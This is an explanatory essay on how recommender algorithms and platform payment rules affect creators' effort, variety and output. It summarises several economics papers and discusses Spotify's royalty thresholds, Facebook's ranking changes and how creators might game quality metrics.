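An ordinary recommender picks the best items from what creators have already uploaded, while one designed with their responses in mind would also consider what its choices lead them to upload next. Researchers have proposed several such designs but have tested them only with mathematics and simulated creators. Platforms have changed some of their payment and ranking rules, but there is little evidence on how creators responded.

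### Why effort fades as a recommender learns

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023) look for a way to keep creators working hard over time. In their model, every creator releases something new in each round and one user arrives. The platform has to choose a creator for that user before it can observe the quality of the new work, so it relies on creators' past work. A creator receives a reward of 1 if chosen, minus a deduction for effort whether or not they are chosen, and cares somewhat less about rewards in later rounds.

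The platform uses a standard learning algorithm called Hedge. Apart from a little random exploration, the chance of choosing a creator is proportional to

*exp(η × total value of the creator's past work)*

The learning rate η sets how much each piece of work counts. Engineers often shrink it as data accumulates, for example in proportion to 1/√t after *t* rounds. This makes sense if each creator's quality is fixed, since the ten-thousandth observation adds little to the first 9,999. But creators decide how hard to work each time, and if the next video barely changes their chance of being recommended, they have little reason to make it good.

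Hu and colleagues prove that creators' effort has an upper limit, which falls towards zero over time. Suppose that an effort of 1 costs as much as one recommendation is worth, that doubling effort quadruples its cost, that a reward in the next round is worth 90% of one now, and that η is 1/√t. With almost no exploration, the limit after t rounds is about 9/√t, which is 0.9 after 100 rounds and 0.09 after 10,000. A related algorithm that learns only from the work it recommended has the same problem.

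Their simplest remedy is to set a quality threshold and permanently stop recommending anyone who falls below it. With the same costs, the highest threshold that works is just under

*√(0.9 ÷ number of creators)*

With 10 creators, the platform can set the effort threshold as high as 0.3, and creators stay at that level until the final round. If the platform demands more, creators do better by making nothing, collecting recommendations until the platform reacts, and accepting removal. With 100 creators, each has a smaller audience to lose, so the threshold can't exceed about 0.09.

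A second algorithm gives each creator a separate target, so that one makes jazz and another makes rap. Creators who don't have to share an audience have more to lose, so they will work harder to keep it. In the extreme case, a single creator who gets every user can be held to an effort of 0.95. However, this algorithm recommends creators based on their targets rather than their work, so a newcomer who makes better jazz can't gain an audience.

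Hu and colleagues' proofs assume that creators know the algorithm and that the platform sees the quality of everyone's work after each round. Because removal is permanent, a platform that wrongly failed 1% of good videos would, within a year, remove about 41% of creators who upload a good video every week.

### Ten musicians and twenty listeners

Punishing low effort doesn't by itself stop creators from crowding into one popular genre. In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) address this by changing how the platform rewards creators. They aim to maximize social welfare, which is the value users get from content minus the cost of making it.

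A small version of the paper's main example has 20 listeners, each of whom hears one song. Eleven want pop, and the other nine each want a different niche genre. Ten musicians can make any genre at no cost. For each listener, the musicians who make the genre that listener wants split 1 unit of reward equally.

If all ten musicians make pop, they earn 1.1 each. A musician who switched to a niche would earn 1, so nobody switches, and the nine listeners who like the niches get nothing they like. If one musician made pop and the others covered the nine niches, all 20 listeners would be happy. But each niche musician could then earn 5.5 by moving to pop, so it wouldn't last.

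Yao and colleagues prove that the problem arises under any reward rule with two properties: better-matched content earns at least as much as worse-matched content, and the total paid to all creators never falls when one of them improves. In large markets like the example, where users pay attention to at most *K* items, the equilibrium achieves no more than *K*/(*K* + 1) of the best possible welfare, or half when *K* is 1. A fixed royalty pool like Spotify's has the second property because the total stays the same whatever musicians release.

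Paying more for better content isn't the mistake here. The trouble is that ten pop musicians together still collect 11 units when nine of them add nothing. The proposed rule keeps the first property and drops the second. For listeners who hear only one song, it becomes:

*reward = score of the best match − score of the second-best match*

A lone pop musician now earns 11. If a second one joins with an equally good song, both earn nothing from pop fans, so the second is better off in an empty niche. With the right settings, the general version rewards each creator by exactly what users would lose if that creator's work disappeared. When a creator gains by changing their own work, welfare then rises by the same amount. The best outcome is therefore always an equilibrium, although creators could also settle on a worse one.

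In simulations with 10 creators, using both invented users and film ratings from MovieLens, the new rules generally produced higher welfare than rewards based on exposure or engagement. Among the invented users, most of the gain went to those with less common tastes, and the largest group stayed about as satisfied as before. The advantage shrank when creators found it harder to leave the style they started with, as many real musicians would.

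The rule would be hard to defend to creators. Two equally good pop songs would earn nothing from 11 listeners who would love either one. Someone who uploads a near-copy of a hit could wipe out the original artist's income, so the platform would also have to detect copies. Yao and colleagues also assume that the platform knows exactly how well each item suits each user.

### Precise matching can reduce output

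Creators can also respond by making more or less of the same thing. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who each have a fixed topic and quality and choose only how much to produce. The platform chooses how closely to follow users' preferences and how much to explore, aiming to maximize a weighted sum of user satisfaction and the total volume of content.

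For example, suppose two video makers compete for an audience worth 100 and each video costs 1 to make. Viewers get 1 unit of satisfaction from the first creator's videos and 0.5 from the second's. In this case both creators make the same number of videos in equilibrium, and the totals depend on how strongly the platform favours the better match:

| First creator's share of views | Average satisfaction | Total videos |
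|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0.75 | 50 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 32 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 18 |

If a platform already sends 90% of viewers to one of two creators, extra videos from either would barely change the split. If it chooses videos at random, views depend only on volume, so both creators compete by uploading more. Yao and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tastes, more precise matching always raises satisfaction but, beyond some point, always lowers output, for any number of creators.

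They then simulated 200 creators and 1,000 users with varied tastes, and found the same trade-off. A program that tuned the amount of exploration for each user raised the combined objective by more than 20% compared with nearly exact matching. It explored more for users who liked many creators about equally, since a less precise match was nearly as good for them. The size of that gain depends on the weight the researchers chose to give volume in the objective.

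The paper also describes Instagram data in which creators who got more views tended to post more, but it omits the details because of a confidentiality agreement. The random boosts on other platforms are better evidence that exposure affects output.

More output isn't always worth having. Listeners who get more than 100,000 new songs a day probably wouldn't notice 10% fewer, though followers of a local news site with two reporters might notice a similar fall. This model also leaves out a drawback of exploration. Hron and colleagues found that a lot of exploration pushes creators towards the same kind of work.

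### Showing videos for the creator's sake

Chen and colleagues model an advertising-funded platform that can sell viewers' attention to advertisers or use it to reward creators. They start with a platform that shows people everything in their favourite category regardless of quality. Creators get the same audience however good their work is, so they put in no effort and viewers leave.

Requiring a minimum quality for recommendation partly restores creators' effort. Suppose quality equals ability times effort, and an audience is worth 10 units of effort to a creator. If the platform requires a quality of 20, a creator with an ability of 4 puts in 5 units and one with an ability of 2 puts in 10. A creator with an ability of 1 would need 20 units and gives up. Raising the requirement to 30 gets better work from the first creator but drives out the second.

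Chen and colleagues use the threshold only to illustrate the idea. The most profitable policy also includes what they call attention subsidies, where the platform shows people content that isn't worth their time to reward its creator. For instance, a viewer might spend 1 unit of attention on a cookery video worth 0.8 to them, a loss of 0.2. If the larger audience leads the cook to make better videos and 100 fans each gain 0.01, their total gain is 1. The platform can then show the fans more advertisements before they leave.

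Especially able creators may also get an audience from outside their category, including people with no interest in cookery. If the platform can also pay creators, then under fairly mild conditions it rewards those below a certain ability with exposure alone and those above it with both exposure and cash. If advertising becomes more profitable, the platform relies more on cash and less on showing people videos from categories they don't care about.

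Under this design, a recommendation no longer has to benefit the person who receives it. The design may also shut out weaker creators and entire niche categories, and it aims for advertising revenue rather than viewers' welfare. Chen and colleagues derive these results mathematically and haven't tested the design on a platform.

### Spotify stops paying for unpopular tracks

Spotify has used a threshold in its payment rules, although it measures popularity rather than quality. Since April 2024, a track has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties, according to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*. The track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret so that people can't cheat to reach it.

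The distributor TuneCore gives the example of a track with 750 streams in its first month and 500 in its second. The track earns royalties on the 500 but never on the 750. Spotify rechecks each track every month, so a track can lose its eligibility later.

Spotify's *Why don't songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* says that the excluded tracks had earned an average of $0.02 a month and made up about 0.5% of streams. Distributors usually require a balance of at least $2 before an artist can withdraw money, so many of these payments never reached anyone. The excluded tracks' share of the royalty pool now goes to the remaining tracks. In CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023), Kenny Barr points out that rightsholders receive this money in proportion to their streams, which favours the biggest stars.

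Spotify also changed the rules for what it calls functional noise, which includes white noise, nature sounds and recordings of silence. These tracks must now last at least two minutes to earn royalties. Those that qualify are paid 80% less than other tracks, according to Soundrop's *Spotify monetization eligibility and sales reports*. An hour of rain sounds could previously earn royalties for 120 plays of 30 seconds each. It can now earn them for at most 30 plays, each paid at a fifth of the usual rate, which is equivalent to 6 ordinary plays.

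This removes 95% of the reward for very short noise tracks. But an hour of two-minute tracks still earns five times as much as an hour of ten-minute tracks, so uploaders have a reason to cut recordings into two-minute tracks instead of 30-second ones. They could also add a few quiet piano notes to the rain and call it ambient music. A researcher could check for both responses by comparing uploads from before and after 2024.

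### Did musicians upload less?

The available figures cover all streaming services together and come from the data company Luminate. The number of new tracks a day fell slightly in the year the rules took effect, as Music Business Worldwide's *There are now more than 200m tracks on audio streaming services* (2025) reports. It then rose again, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026). The 2023 share of little-played tracks comes from Music Business Worldwide's *The MBW Database*:

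| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tracks per day | 103,500 | 99,000 | 106,000 |
| Share of all tracks with no more than about 1,000 plays that year | 86% | – | 88% |

Independent labels and self-releasing artists, who are the most likely to fall below the threshold, uploaded about 12% more tracks a day in 2025 than in 2024. Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal Music Group, credited reforms of this kind with stemming the rise in "irrelevant uploads", but these figures aren't enough to tell whether he is right. AI-generated music was spreading at the same time, so uploads might have risen faster without the reform.

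A large response would have been surprising, because most of the affected tracks lost about two cents a month, and probably no one recorded them for that money. The noise rules took away much more money per track, so they should have had a bigger effect, but a total for all music can't show it.

Spotify's removal of suspected AI-generated spam from its recommendations is closer to the removal rule that Hu and colleagues propose. Unlike their rule, it penalises tracks rather than their uploaders, so someone who can easily generate a thousand more tracks loses very little.

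### Facebook reduces some of its 2018 weights

According to Hagey and Horwitz, in spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only if they were about civic issues or health. Early tests had suggested that this would reduce the spread of false content. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change to other topics if it would noticeably reduce the interactions that the 2018 ranking was meant to increase. Later that year, Facebook also stopped giving angry reactions any weight in its ranking.

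These changes are a limited test of whether creators reverse course when the incentive weakens. The social media team at Poland's Confederation party noticed little difference, but this is one party's impression, and comments and reshares still counted in the ranking. Shen's study of headlines is better evidence, but it covers newspapers rather than parties and a different ranking change. No one has reliably measured whether political parties became less negative after 2020.

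Parties might not have changed back even if the new ranking gave them a reason to. A party that has spent two years attracting followers by attacking its opponents has an audience that expects attacks.

### What counts as quality?

All four proposals assume that the platform can tell how good a piece of work is or how well it suits each user. Chen and colleagues suggest that in practice a platform would show new content to small groups of viewers and infer its quality from engagement. But creators can learn to increase engagement, often with less effort than it takes to improve quality.

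Suppose a platform removes anyone whose videos score below 10. A unit of quality adds 1 to the score and takes 1 unit of effort, while a unit of clickbait also adds 1 but takes only 0.5. The easiest way to pass is to make 10 units of clickbait and no quality. Raising the threshold to 20 only doubles the clickbait. The platform has restored creators' effort, but viewers are worse off.

Page (2024), in *A Case for Completion*, proposes paying more for songs that people play to the end, which might be a better sign of quality than playing 30 seconds. Page, a former chief economist of Spotify, reports modelling in which people finish long songs as often as short ones. If so, the bonus wouldn't favour short songs. But Schnidman's estimates suggest that people finish longer songs less often, in which case musicians could earn the bonus more often by shortening their songs.

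A platform could use measures that are harder to fake. It could wait to see whether viewers come back weeks later, or have people review a random sample of uploads. Both would weaken the threat of removal, because creators could get away with poor work for longer. Extending Hu and colleagues' example with 10 creators gives a rough idea of how much:

| How the platform checks quality | Highest effort it can demand |
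|---|---|
| Every upload, with removal in the next round | 0.30 |
| Every upload, with removal after 12 rounds | 0.17 |
| A random 5% of uploads, with removal in the next round | 0.18 |

Checking only one upload in 20 preserves more than half of creators' effort, because a creator who is caught loses every future recommendation. For music, that would mean checking 5,300 of the 106,000 tracks uploaded each day. At three minutes each, listening would take 265 hours, a full day's work for more than 30 people. A large service could afford that, but musicians would then have a reason to learn what those reviewers like.
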